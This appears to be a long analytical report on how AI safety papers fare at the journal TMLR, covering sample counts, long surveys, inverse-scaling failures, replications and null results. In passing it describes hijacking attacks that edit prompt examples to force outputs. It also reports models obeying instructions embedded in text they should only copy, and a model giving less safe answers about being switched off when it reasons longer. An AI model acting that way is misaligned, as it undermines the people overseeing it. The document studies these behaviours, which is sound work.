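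Both papers are about alignment as most machine learning researchers use the word. Their techniques could make a model more honest or just more entertaining, depending on what people are asked to prefer, so they don't necessarily make models safer. Yin and colleagues tested theirs on three general benchmarks for chat models. Neither paper therefore meets the strict rule.

The remaining five papers deal with factual reliability. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh studied 15 chat models and found that the probabilities the models assigned to their multiple-choice answers were consistently poor estimates of how often those answers were right. But in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones, so a model could do better by declining to answer when the probability was low.

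*HalluEntity* tested ways to detect invented names, dates and similar details, using 17 models. Methods that relied on the probability of individual tokens flagged too many details as false. Methods that considered the context did better but still left room for improvement. Another paper, in TMLR's issue of 21 September, improves a different detection method, which asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. The new version needed only 53% as many answers to detect errors equally well.

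In *Shared Imagination*, from TMLR's August issue, one language model wrote questions about made-up concepts, for example in physics, and another model answered them. The models agreed on the answers far more often than one would expect, even though the questions had no true answers. If this holds more widely, a developer can't safely assume that a claim is true because several models agree on it.

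In the last of the five, Piché and colleagues trained models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a target the user sets. The retrained models invented fewer facts on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Piché and colleagues open by saying that models need such restraint to be deployed safely, so the paper could arguably count as strict. That would raise the strict total to 4, or 2.6%.

### Topics missing from the sample

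None of the 151 papers tests a model for dangerous abilities or deliberate deception. None covers AI governance or makes a conceptual argument about how future systems might behave. The journal's scope largely excludes those last two kinds of work, but it easily covers evaluations of dangerous behaviour.

TMLR may publish such papers even though there were none among the 151. If they made up 2% of the journal, a random sample of this size would still miss them all about one time in 20. At that rate, TMLR could have published 28 in 2025. It had also published evaluations of other kinds of unwanted behaviour before then, including *Inverse Scaling* in 2023.

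The digests list authors without their affiliations, so they can't show which universities and companies publish the most safety work in TMLR. A few names recur. Casper co-wrote two of the three strict papers and led the 2023 survey on the limits of human feedback. David Krueger co-wrote the representation engineering survey and one of the borderline papers discussed below. A small group of safety researchers may publish in the journal repeatedly, though three papers are far too few to establish that.

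Three of the ten broad papers received a Featured or Survey Certification when TMLR accepted them. Of the other 141 papers, 7 received a Featured, Survey or Reproducibility Certification. The difference is large, but probably not because TMLR's editors favour safety work. Two of the three are surveys, which have their own certification, and well-known surveys are the kind of paper that could have drawn attention to these issues.

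### Borderline cases

Another 18 papers came close enough to deserve a mention. Neither total includes them.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Robustness and attacks (8) | Hijacking attacks on transformers that learn from examples in a prompt; training networks so that their robustness is easier to verify; guarantees against poisoned training data; a robustness benchmark for models that track motion in video; attacks on graph transformers; a defence for image classifiers; a theoretical study of attacks on classifiers; a test of whether domain adaptation makes Bayesian inference more robust |
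| Explanations and bias (5) | Simple rules that explain a classifier's confident predictions; a significance test for explanations of graph networks; recurring behaviours in reinforcement learning agents; using explanations to stop models relying on misleading features; a replication of a method for finding visual biases |
| Training data (2) | Removing knowledge from a trained image classifier; comparing attacks that reveal whether someone's data was used in training |
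| Unfamiliar inputs (1) | Detecting images unlike those in the training data |
| Control over text (2) | Adapting a language model to one person's preferences; blending models to control the style of their output |

The paper on hijacking attacks, which Krueger co-wrote, has the best claim to inclusion. An attacker edits the examples in a prompt to force a particular output, which resembles a real threat to language models. The attacks often fail to transfer between larger transformers that differ only in their random starting point. This suggests that the same training recipe can produce models that solve a task in different ways, which would interest anyone who wants to generalise from the internals of one network. However, the transformers in the paper only learn simple linear models, and the authors present the work as a contribution to understanding that kind of learning.

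A critic could reasonably object to leaving out the robustness papers. An image classifier that fails when somebody alters a few pixels is unreliable, and the broad rule already includes work on another kind of unreliability, factual errors by language models. The verification paper in TMLR's August issue cites the safety of neural networks as the reason for the research.

The argument against counting these papers is that they mostly study systems built for a single narrow task. Researchers worked on such problems long before they worried about the goals of general-purpose AI, and an estimate that combined both kinds of work would be of little use in judging whether TMLR suits an alignment researcher. Robustness specialists may prefer to classify the papers differently. Including all 18 borderline papers would bring the total to 28, or 18.5% of the sample, with an interval from 13.2% to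 25.5%.

The definition therefore matters more than the sample size. A much larger sample would narrow the intervals, but people would still disagree about whether safety research makes up 2%, 7% or 19% of the journal. A figure for a conference or another journal can be compared with TMLR's only if it is clear which of these definitions it uses.

### Why searching for keywords doesn't work

None of the ten papers in this sample that meet the broad rule has "align" or "safe" in its title, so a quicker count that searched titles for those words would have missed them all. Four of the 151 titles contain "align" in some form, but none of those papers meets even the broad rule.

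*Getting aligned on representational alignment*, in TMLR's issue of 26 October, has the most misleading title. It surveys ways to measure whether brains and AI systems represent the world similarly, and discusses whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour. That question might eventually matter for safety, since a model that organises concepts as people do could be easier to direct. But the paper is mainly meant to help cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers share their methods.

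The other three titles use the word in different senses:

- *Aligned Representation Pairs for Anomaly Detection*, from the issue of 21 September, is about spotting unusual images, especially medical ones;
- *Domain Alignment for Point Cloud*, the end of a longer title from 28 September, is about helping models cope with differences between sets of 3D data;
- *Unlearning Misalignment for Personalized LLM Adaptation*, from 5 October, treats a response as misaligned if it doesn't suit the tastes of a particular user.

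Only the last of these is even borderline.

Searching the abstracts for "align" or "safe" would miss all three strict papers. Casper and his co-authors write about "harmful unintended behaviors", and the mechanistic interpretability survey refers to "greater assurance over AI system behavior". The search would also pick up a drug design paper in TMLR's issue of 5 October, which mentions aligning generative models with human preferences because it borrows a technique from language models to design molecules.

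More specific words can work better. Searching the titles for "hallucinat" finds three papers, all of which meet the broad rule. But "hallucination" has another meaning in protein modeling, as in *Dynamics-inspired Structure Hallucination for Protein-protein Interaction Modeling*, which is on the J2C list of 26 October.

A more reliable approach would be to search for a long list of terms, read every abstract that comes up, and then read a random sample of the remaining abstracts to estimate how many safety papers the search missed. Two people should classify the papers separately, because a single reader's decisions on borderline cases could easily change the result.

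### From accepted papers to the wider field

TMLR's share of the world's safety research depends on how many safety papers are written each year, which even a perfect count of the journal's own papers wouldn't show. Suppose TMLR publishes 28 papers a year that meet the strict definition of safety work, or 2% of the journal. If researchers write 280 such papers a year, TMLR publishes a tenth of them and is an important outlet, but if they write 2,800, it publishes only 1%.

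The count also doesn't measure how often TMLR rejects safety papers, which matters a lot to authors deciding where to submit. If safety papers make up 2% of accepted papers, they might also make up 2% of submissions, or they might make up 4% and be accepted at half the overall rate.

The digests offer a way to find out, because they also print the abstracts of new submissions. The 28 September issue, for example, includes *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, which is about making it harder to restore knowledge that developers have removed from a model. A researcher could classify every submission over several months and later look up the decisions on OpenReview, though the resulting acceptance rate would leave out desk rejections. Papers are easy to follow this way. One on how to group data values when training decision trees was among the new submissions on 10 August and among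 the accepted papers eight weeks later, on 5 October.

A low share of safety papers in TMLR could mean that researchers tried the journal and found it unsuitable, or that they were content with a preprint and never considered the journal. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the researchers.

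## How long safety papers have fared

Two of the three papers that met the strict rule in the 2025 sample were long surveys. TMLR had published long safety papers before 2025, including the 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The survey of human feedback

In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly.

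When the survey's preprint came out in July 2023, companies were using RLHF to train GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's flaws, but Casper and colleagues thought little public work had set them out systematically. The survey has 32 authors and covers more than 250 papers.

Its central part follows the steps of RLHF. Some problems arise when people give feedback, some when developers train the reward model, and some when they use it to train the final system. Others come from training the reward model and the final system together. The paper calls a problem tractable if a better version of RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method.

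"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies the mistakes of tired or hurried raters as a tractable problem, because developers can reduce them even if some will always remain. It classifies people's inability to judge difficult work well as a fundamental one. In one experiment the paper cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two labels is not sharp.

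The rest of the survey covers safety methods that could make up for RLHF's failures and details that companies should disclose about their training so that outsiders can audit it. The main text is almost certainly well over 12 pages, since the discussion of problems with human feedback is still under way on page 7 of the preprint.

### Four more long papers

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is much broader. It describes 18 obstacles to making language models safe and poses over 200 research questions, each meant to be roughly big enough for a graduate thesis. The main content takes up about 100 pages, and the paper opens with advice for readers who won't read all of it.

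The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) first appeared as a preprint, and TMLR listed it in September 2025. It discusses unsolved problems in the field's methods, its practical uses, and its relations with policy and society.

A week later TMLR listed the other long survey from the sample, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), and gave it a Survey Certification. The survey reviews over 130 papers on steering models by changing their internal activity. For instance, researchers can record this activity when they tell a model to be honest and again when they tell it to lie, then use the difference to push the model towards truthful answers.

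The last of the four, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, which it calls scenarios. Only part of it is safety work, because it measured accuracy and efficiency as well as toxicity, bias and the ability to generate disinformation. ML Anthology lists HELM among TMLR's papers from 2023. It later received one of the two Outstanding Certifications of December 2024, according to Cho and colleagues, who link to its review page.

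| Subject | Authors | Length or coverage | Preprint | TMLR | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of RLHF | 32 | Over 250 papers reviewed | July 2023 | December 2023 | Survey |
| Challenges in alignment and safety | 42 | About 100 pages of main text | April 2024 | September 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 29 | Open problems in methods, applications and policy | January 2025 | September 2025 | Survey |
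| Representation engineering | 5 | Just over 40 pages of main text; over 130 papers reviewed | February 2025 | September 2025 | Survey |
| HELM | 50 | 30 models, 42 scenarios | November 2022 | 2023 | Outstanding |

For the four surveys, between four and eight months passed from preprint to publication, although such gaps don't measure how long the reviews took.

### What the extra pages allow

TMLR presents itself as a venue for shorter manuscripts but sets no upper limit on length. This mattered greatly for Anwar and colleagues, whose paper gives each of its 18 challenges about five and a half pages, enough for background, related work and suggestions for research. In a 12-page paper, each challenge would get two-thirds of a page, with no room for an introduction.

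"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" could instead have been 18 short papers, since readers can follow each challenge on its own. But TMLR would then have needed 54 reviews instead of three, and a newcomer choosing a research topic would have had to find the papers and work out how they fit together.

A long, mainly technical paper can apparently also include subjects that TMLR might not accept on their own. Anwar and colleagues devote roughly a dozen pages to governance, and other pages to how language models affect jobs, inequality and education. This doesn't help a researcher who has written only about licensing or liability.

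For evaluations, the main benefit of length is breadth. Liang and colleagues found that models had previously been tested on an average of 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenario in common. They raised the average to 96.0% and tested the models under the same conditions. Using the same conditions matters because changing how a prompt's examples were presented could move one model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%.

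"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" measured more than accuracy. TNLG v2, a model built by Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the researchers changed the text, for example by adding typos. A short paper might have had room only for the first score, which makes the model look far more dependable than it is.

### Evidence that reviewers may skip

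Authors still use appendices, which TMLR's reviewers don't have to read, even though the journal lets them use as many pages as they need to put all their important evidence in the main text.

Casper and colleagues explain in an appendix why they called each problem tractable or fundamental. These labels are probably the most disputable part of the survey, because calling a problem fundamental implies that companies can't fix it by improving RLHF. A reviewer who read only the main text would have seen arguments about the problems but not the full case for the labels.

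Wehner and colleagues conclude that representation engineering tends to control models better than prompting or further training does. This conclusion depends on comparisons in the papers they found, and researchers who invent a technique have a reason to publish comparisons that it wins. To judge the conclusion, a reviewer would need to know how Wehner and colleagues searched for papers and which ones they left out. They put their literature search in an appendix, on page 60.

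HELM has a similar problem with contamination: if a model saw the test questions during training, its score may partly reflect memory. Liang and colleagues admit that they have a limited understanding of how far contamination undermines their results, and they put all the evidence they know of in Appendix G. Despite this disclosure, reviewers could have approved the paper without examining the problem.

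The HELM team used about 12.2 billion tokens, which is nearly 50 gigabytes of text at four characters a token. TMLR accepts up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material, so it can preserve only a tiny part of the raw data from an evaluation of this size. The team released all the prompts and answers publicly, so anyone can check them.

Reviewers may also read the main text less carefully as it gets longer. They have four weeks for any paper over 12 pages. To finish 100 pages in that time, a reviewer has to read about three and a half pages a day, compared with less than one for a 12-page paper due in two weeks. Anwar and colleagues suggest that busy readers look through the summaries and pick the sections that interest them. If the reviewers did the same, there may be sections that none of them read carefully.

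### When the experts are all authors

Suitable reviewers can also be hard to find for large surveys. The paper on alignment and safety has 42 authors and lists 23 affiliations, including Cambridge, Oxford, MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. TMLR's conflict-of-interest rules cover people at an author's recent institutions and anyone who has collaborated with the author in the past three years. In a small field, that could rule out most of the people who know the literature best.

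The action editor then has to look further away for reviewers, perhaps in neighbouring areas. These reviewers may be better at noticing assumptions that everyone in the field shares, but they are less likely to notice that the survey misdescribes a paper or leaves out an important one. Because the survey has dozens of expert authors, some of these mistakes will have been caught before submission, so the loss may be modest.

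Teams of this size could also run into the author quotas. A paper with 42 authors would use only about 0.1 of each author's annual quota of 2, but a single author who has already used up their quota could keep the whole team from submitting.

TMLR also requires each author to take full responsibility for everything in the published paper. This fits poorly with a survey that combines many people's opinions. The January 2025 preprint by Sharkey and colleagues includes a notice that its views don't necessarily reflect those of any individual author. Someone can vouch for a paper's accuracy without sharing every opinion in it, but a reader may reasonably wonder who endorses a disputed recommendation. A large team should resolve this before submitting, for example by stating in the text where the authors disagree.

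### Fixed papers about changing models

HELM was intended as a "living benchmark", with models and tests added over time. A journal article normally can't change after publication, so the paper presents the method and first results, and the benchmark is maintained separately as software and a website.

The software did develop, and its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists newer tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and covers models that handle images as well as text. But on 1 June 2026, about three and a half years after the preprint, the software went into maintenance mode, which usually means that developers will repair it but no longer expand it.

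The paper therefore remains useful for its method and as a historical record, but its rankings are of little use to anyone choosing a model today. Liang and colleagues partly expected this. They reported that open models lagged behind closed ones, but warned that the gap reflected the models they had tested and could grow or shrink.

Surveys go out of date in a different way, because researchers keep publishing. Wehner and colleagues counted over 100 papers on representation engineering in the year before their preprint. At that pace, nearly 60 more would have appeared in the seven months between the preprint and TMLR's listing of the survey. The team could add some of these during review, but not afterwards, and TMLR's ban on reused text rules out an ordinary second edition.

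The parts of a survey that don't depend on particular models should last longer. If people can't judge very difficult work, RLHF will have that weakness whichever model a company trains. Casper and colleagues expected some of their technical claims to become outdated, but thought the questions they raised would still deserve attention. Authors who want a long paper to remain useful could keep such general arguments separate from descriptions of current systems.

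### Interactive papers

On 25 November 2025, TMLR announced *TMLR Beyond PDF*, an HTML-based submission format that lets authors include videos and interactive figures. Hadsell and colleagues had raised the idea when the journal opened in 2022, and Cho and colleagues reported at the end of 2024 that they were testing a working version.

Machine learning researchers had few other places to publish in this way. Distill, a peer-reviewed journal that encouraged authors to go beyond traditional academic forms, is on indefinite hiatus.

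The format could make long evaluations much easier to read. HELM's core scenarios alone have 98 combinations of scenario and measure for each of up to 30 models, or up to 2,940 results. In a PDF, authors have to choose which results to chart. In an interactive table, a reader could sort the models by toxicity and see how accurate the least toxic ones are. An interpretability paper could let readers click on a word and see which parts of a network respond to it.

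This would help readers more than reviewers. Three reviewers can't check every view in an interactive figure, so they would have to trust that the views they didn't open are as sound as the ones they did. They may also be tempted to judge a paper by how impressive it looks. A figure that loads its data from another website could change or stop working after acceptance, even though the text stays fixed.

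HTML doesn't keep results from going out of date either, since the published version is still final. Authors who want to keep adding new models will need a separate website, like the HELM team's.

### What the successes leave out

These five papers show that TMLR will publish very long safety work and sometimes honour it. They don't show how often it rejects such work, because five acceptances could have come from six submissions or from 50.

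These five papers aren't typical of what TMLR accepts, either. At least four have a certification for quality, while at most about 9% of the journal's 2024 papers received a Featured, Survey or Reproducibility Certification. Well-known papers are easier to find, so a 60-page survey that few people noticed would probably be missing from any list like this one.

The five papers are also not independent tests of the journal, because Casper and Krueger, whose names recurred in the 2025 sample, each co-authored three of the four surveys. Authors who have been through TMLR's review before know what its editors expect, and an author new to the journal might do worse with an equally long manuscript.

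A researcher could get a better answer by taking a random sample of submissions on OpenReview, counting the pages of main text in the first version of each, and comparing the acceptance rates of long and short papers. Surveys would need a separate comparison, since they tend to be long and reviewers may judge them differently from experimental papers. The sample would still exclude desk rejections, which could matter if action editors turn away very long papers because they can't find anyone willing to review them.

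## How negative results and replications have fared

Some kinds of negative result are easier to publish than others. Researchers who show that an AI system fails have something definite to report, although a newer system may soon succeed. Those who can't replicate a published result have to convince reviewers that they didn't make a mistake. Those who find that a method has no effect have to show that their experiment was large enough to detect one.

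### A contest to find failures

Larger language models trained on more data usually perform better. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, with up to $250,000 in prizes, to find tasks that show the opposite trend, which they call inverse scaling. Their 2023 TMLR paper, *Inverse Scaling*, reports the results.

Each entry had to include at least 300 test questions and show the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win with a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people check samples of the answers, because anyone could fake inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong. On every winning task, the checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers.

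The contest attracted 99 entries over two rounds, some of them resubmissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, largely because the entrants hadn't shown convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences in practice, something TMLR's criteria don't require.

The paper groups the 11 tasks by four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Tasks | Example of a wrong answer |
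|---|---|---|
| The model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt | 4 | The prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" that starts "Absence makes the heart grow", and the model ends it with "fonder" |
| The model imitates mistakes in its training data | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. The model denies that he therefore has no pet |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model answers "dog" |
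| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | 2 | In every example, good bets won and bad bets lost. The model then approves a bad bet because it won |

These explanations are tentative, and the contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants looked for failures and the judges kept only the most convincing ones.

### What happened with larger models

Some of the trends reversed when Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, and on the last it rose throughout.

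The beagle question illustrates their explanation, which they call speculative. Small models can't handle the question and answer at random. Medium-sized models can identify a beagle as a dog but don't account for the word "not", so they do worse than chance. Large enough models account for the "not" and answer correctly.

*Inverse Scaling* disputes how much these reversals show. On three of the six tasks that supposedly recovered, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Wei and colleagues count any late improvement as a recovery, but warn that the tasks are not solved. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic question about pets but worse than random on the altered quotes.

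The trend was the opposite on one task, where models had to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions in them. Performance first improved with scale, then got worse as larger models began to follow those instructions.

McKenzie and colleagues claimed that scale alone may not bring progress on some tasks, and that trends in small models are an unreliable guide to large ones. The reversals in the PaLM results are evidence for the second claim. They contradict the stronger claim that larger models would keep getting worse on all 11 tasks, but McKenzie and colleagues did not make that claim.

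### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually improves their answers. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, another TMLR paper, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which more reasoning makes their answers worse. They tested nine models, including several from Anthropic and OpenAI. In some experiments they controlled how much a model reasoned, and in others they left the length up to the model.

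Some of the questions were trivial but looked like famous puzzles. In one, the text mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer. They matched the question to the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution.

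Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this.

The third kind of task used 200 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. DeepSeek R1 was clearly less accurate when it reasoned for longer. The results for OpenAI's o3 were less clear. When the researchers controlled the length of its reasoning, its losses of accuracy were within the margin of error, and it improved on the largest puzzles.

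A reader of the LessWrong post presenting *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* raised a good objection. A confusing question may make a model both reason for longer and answer wrongly, in which case the extra reasoning didn't cause the error.

This applies most clearly to the experiments in which the model determined how long it reasoned. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently in those experiments than in the controlled ones. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when nobody sets a limit, but the reader's explanation would predict the same pattern. The controlled experiments are better evidence, at least where the researchers compared average results across reasoning limits.

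Both inverse scaling papers later became ICLR posters, with *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* appearing in 2026. Reporting failures didn't keep them out of TMLR or a large conference. The two cases aren't independent, though, because Ethan Perez of Anthropic had a senior role in both.

### Replications and the reproducibility challenge

Many of TMLR's replications are connected with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018. Participants originally picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, this worked well as an exercise for students, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it.

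The organisers later decided that readers learned too little from a simple verdict on whether a paper was reproducible. They found that the most insightful entries tested particular claims in new settings and explored their limits. TMLR similarly distinguishes a class report from a reproduction that other researchers can learn from.

The challenge moved to TMLR in 2023. Papers from earlier rounds were published through the journal ReScience. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, with presentations in Sydney in December. Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, and it remains a TMLR paper that is not included in the NeurIPS proceedings. They can't also present it through the Journal-to-Conference track that year.

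NeurIPS promises in its announcement that "negative results and partial failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations." But the review process in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also involves a Reproducibility Certification, which requires a paper to have substantial analysis or experiments of its own. A brief report of a failed replication might therefore get into TMLR but not NeurIPS.

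The call also restricts people to testing results from papers that leading machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. This excludes *Inverse Scaling* because of its age, and much safety research because it exists only as preprints, forum posts or company reports. TMLR's own criteria have no such limit, so a team that fails to reproduce a company's safety claims could still publish there.

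The schedule was tight for anyone who waited until the suggested submission date. NeurIPS asked authors to register their interest by 4 June 2026 and required TMLR's decision by 30 September, 118 days later. At TMLR's 2024 pace, half of long submissions would have taken more than 113 days, so an author with a long replication had good reason to submit it well before June.

### Replications related to safety

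TMLR has certified several replications on subjects close to safety. Its digest of 20 July 2025 lists one by Wiegman and colleagues, who re-examined *Competition of Mechanisms*, an interpretability paper on how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model can answer Rome, following the prompt, or Paris, as it learned in training. An explanation of how one model resolves this conflict may not hold for another, so this kind of research particularly needs replication.

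*Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, by Jerge and Evans, received both a Reproducibility and a Survey Certification, according to TMLR's digest of 15 June 2025. Another certified study, in the 31 August digest, replicates work on whether groups of language-model agents learn to cooperate. ML Anthology also lists a study that replicates a test of how well language models negotiate.

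These papers show that TMLR publishes and rewards replications of research on how language models behave. Because the certification covers both failed and successful replications, it isn't evidence that TMLR treats the two equally well.

A failed replication is harder to defend because the replicator may have changed something important. The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper on the inverse scaling tasks used modified prompts, so a difference from the original results could have come from the wording instead of the larger models. Later versions used the original prompts. A failed replication sent to TMLR would be easier to defend if it did the same before testing variations.

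The choice of reviewers could also cause problems. The people who know an experiment best are often those who ran it first, and they have an interest in defending it. TMLR's conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't necessarily exclude them. Their comments could be very useful for finding mistakes, but an action editor should probably not let them outnumber the other reviewers.

### Null results in an appendix

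*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* contains null results as well as failures. Gema and colleagues gave the models 15 existing safety tests, on subjects such as whether a model accepts changes to its goals, and longer reasoning produced no clear trend on most of them.

The main text focuses on the test with the clearest trends, in which a model is asked how it feels about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the safer answer 60% of the time with little or no reasoning but only 47% with the most reasoning. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% or 72%.

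Picking the clearest test makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Nine models and 15 tests give 135 combinations, and a few would probably show a trend by chance. Gema and colleagues say in the main text that most trends were flat or noisy, and that only Claude Sonnet 4 got consistently worse on the test about being switched off. However, they put most of the other results in an appendix, which reviewers may skip, and the abstract mentions only Claude Sonnet 4.

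TMLR has published null results on safety, but in a paper that also reported a striking positive finding. This gives little evidence of how a paper with only null results would fare.

The LessWrong post gives the null results even less space, with a single remark that most models were stable. Readers who want to know which safety tests showed no effect need the full paper. But the post attracted the objection about confused models, so the informal version was useful for getting criticism.

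Researchers also publish null results informally, without a journal paper. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an online post that it had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Other teams can learn about a method's problems from a post like this months before a journal would decide whether to publish the results.

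A team that has posted a negative result online could still submit a paper to TMLR later, but if it has given up on the method, it has little reason to spend several more months answering reviewers' questions about it.

### How much data "no improvement" requires

Suppose a team builds an expensive detector for dangerous requests and compares it with a cheap one. The team tests each detector on a separate set of 200 prompts, and each classifies 160 (80%) correctly. The team writes that the expensive detector is no better.

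The data don't support that claim. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two accuracies is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. The expensive detector could really be 5 points better, or 5 points worse, and the team could easily have got the same result.

The researchers could instead claim that the expensive detector is at most 8 points better. The interval, which runs from −7.8 to 7.8 points, barely supports this. If the expensive detector had classified two more prompts correctly, the interval would have run from about −7 to 9 and no longer ruled out an improvement of more than 8 points.

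To reduce the margin to 2 points, the team needs many more prompts for each detector:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 3,070

That is roughly 3,100 prompts each, over 15 times as many as before. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to a quarter takes about 16 times the data.

Testing both detectors on the same prompts usually takes fewer prompts. Suppose the team uses 200 shared prompts and the detectors differ on 20, with each right on 10 of those. The margin of error is then about 4.4 points instead of 8. If the detectors still differed on a tenth of the prompts, about 960 shared prompts would reduce the margin to 2 points.

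Showing that models fail at a task often takes far less data than showing that a method has no effect. On the contest's logic task about pets, most families of models went from almost 100% accuracy to almost 0% as they got larger. With 300 questions, the margin of error for a single accuracy score is at most about 6 points, so a drop that large can't be due to chance. But 300 questions would be nearly useless for ruling out that a method has an effect of 2 or 3 points.

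*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* uses 200 logic puzzles in four sizes, or 50 of each size if they are evenly divided. If a model answers each puzzle once and gets half of them right, its accuracy for one size has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drops for o3 that fell within the margin of error may have been noise, but they could also have been real and fairly large, so they are not evidence that longer reasoning doesn't affect o3.

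### Whether a modest null result is interesting

The team with the two detectors can satisfy the support criterion by narrowing its claim. It still has to meet the interest criterion, and "not more than 8 points better" may sound too weak for anyone to care about.

How much readers learn from a negative result depends on what they expected. If an earlier paper had claimed a 15-point improvement under the same conditions, a result that ruled out anything above 8 points would contradict it, and developers who planned to buy the expensive detector would want to know. If nobody had expected more than 3 points, the experiment could hardly have changed anyone's mind, and a reviewer could reasonably say that readers would learn very little from it.

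If one detector needs ten times as much computing power as the other, a developer might want it only for a gain of at least 10 points. The study with 200 prompts each is then enough to show that it isn't worth using. TMLR mentions "actionable lessons" as one thing that can make a reproducibility report interesting, and advice on which detector to use should qualify.

For another developer, who might screen a million requests a day, one extra percentage point means 10,000 more correct decisions daily, so even the study with 3,100 prompts each would not settle the question. The authors could still publish the result to help the first developer, but they would need to say which decisions it can inform.

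Reviewers may also examine a null result more harshly than a positive one, as the experiments in medicine and psychology suggest. The team can prepare for this by showing that its test could have detected an improvement. For example, it could include a third detector that other researchers have shown to be much better than the cheap one. If the test picks up that difference, reviewers have less reason to blame the null result on a bug.

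The researchers should also decide before the experiment how large an improvement would matter, and explain why in the paper. If they choose the figure afterwards, a reviewer may suspect that they settled on 8 points only because their data couldn't exclude anything smaller.

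## What safety researchers say about choosing TMLR or another outlet

Safety researchers have long argued about whether to seek peer review, but few seem to have written publicly about TMLR. The longest argument follows *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post in which David Krueger urges safety researchers to publish where machine learning researchers will read their work. Krueger and those who replied mostly compare conferences with preprints and forum posts, so their reasons only partly apply to TMLR.

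Testimony like this can't show how common a view is. Only people who care enough reply to a post about publishing, and LessWrong's users probably like forums more than researchers who never visit one do.

### Freedom from deadlines

Zachary Robertson, who audited TMLR's decision times, gives the clearest opinion of the journal. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, he says he likes TMLR and calls rolling submissions and public reviews good ideas. This is one person's opinion, and he is writing about machine learning in general.

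Some editors agree with him about deadlines. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a yearly conference, switched to rolling submissions in October. Its editors say that when all the papers arrive together, they have to assign reviewers by availability more than expertise, and that a shared decision date leaves no time to make up for a reviewer who never submits a review. They hope rolling submissions will help with both problems, but the change is too recent to tell.

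The organisers of the Alignment Journal also chose rolling submissions for safety work. However, they and TMLR's editors each have a journal to promote, and neither group can speak for authors.

### Work that is sound but unfashionable

Neel Nanda mostly writes about mechanistic interpretability and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he says he values large replications of shaky results, failed replications of popular papers and negative results for promising ideas, but thinks many reviewers don't. He also complains that researchers find it less exciting to test a claim properly once somebody has made a weak case for it, even though a proper test may be more useful.

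TMLR's criteria address this complaint by barring reviewers from rejecting a paper for lack of novelty. But Nanda doesn't recommend TMLR in this advice, and he isn't interested in every sound paper. He makes two points that a TMLR reviewer could also raise: he learns little when a standard method works in a standard setting, and he wants evidence that the researchers were competent before he draws any conclusion from a failed project.

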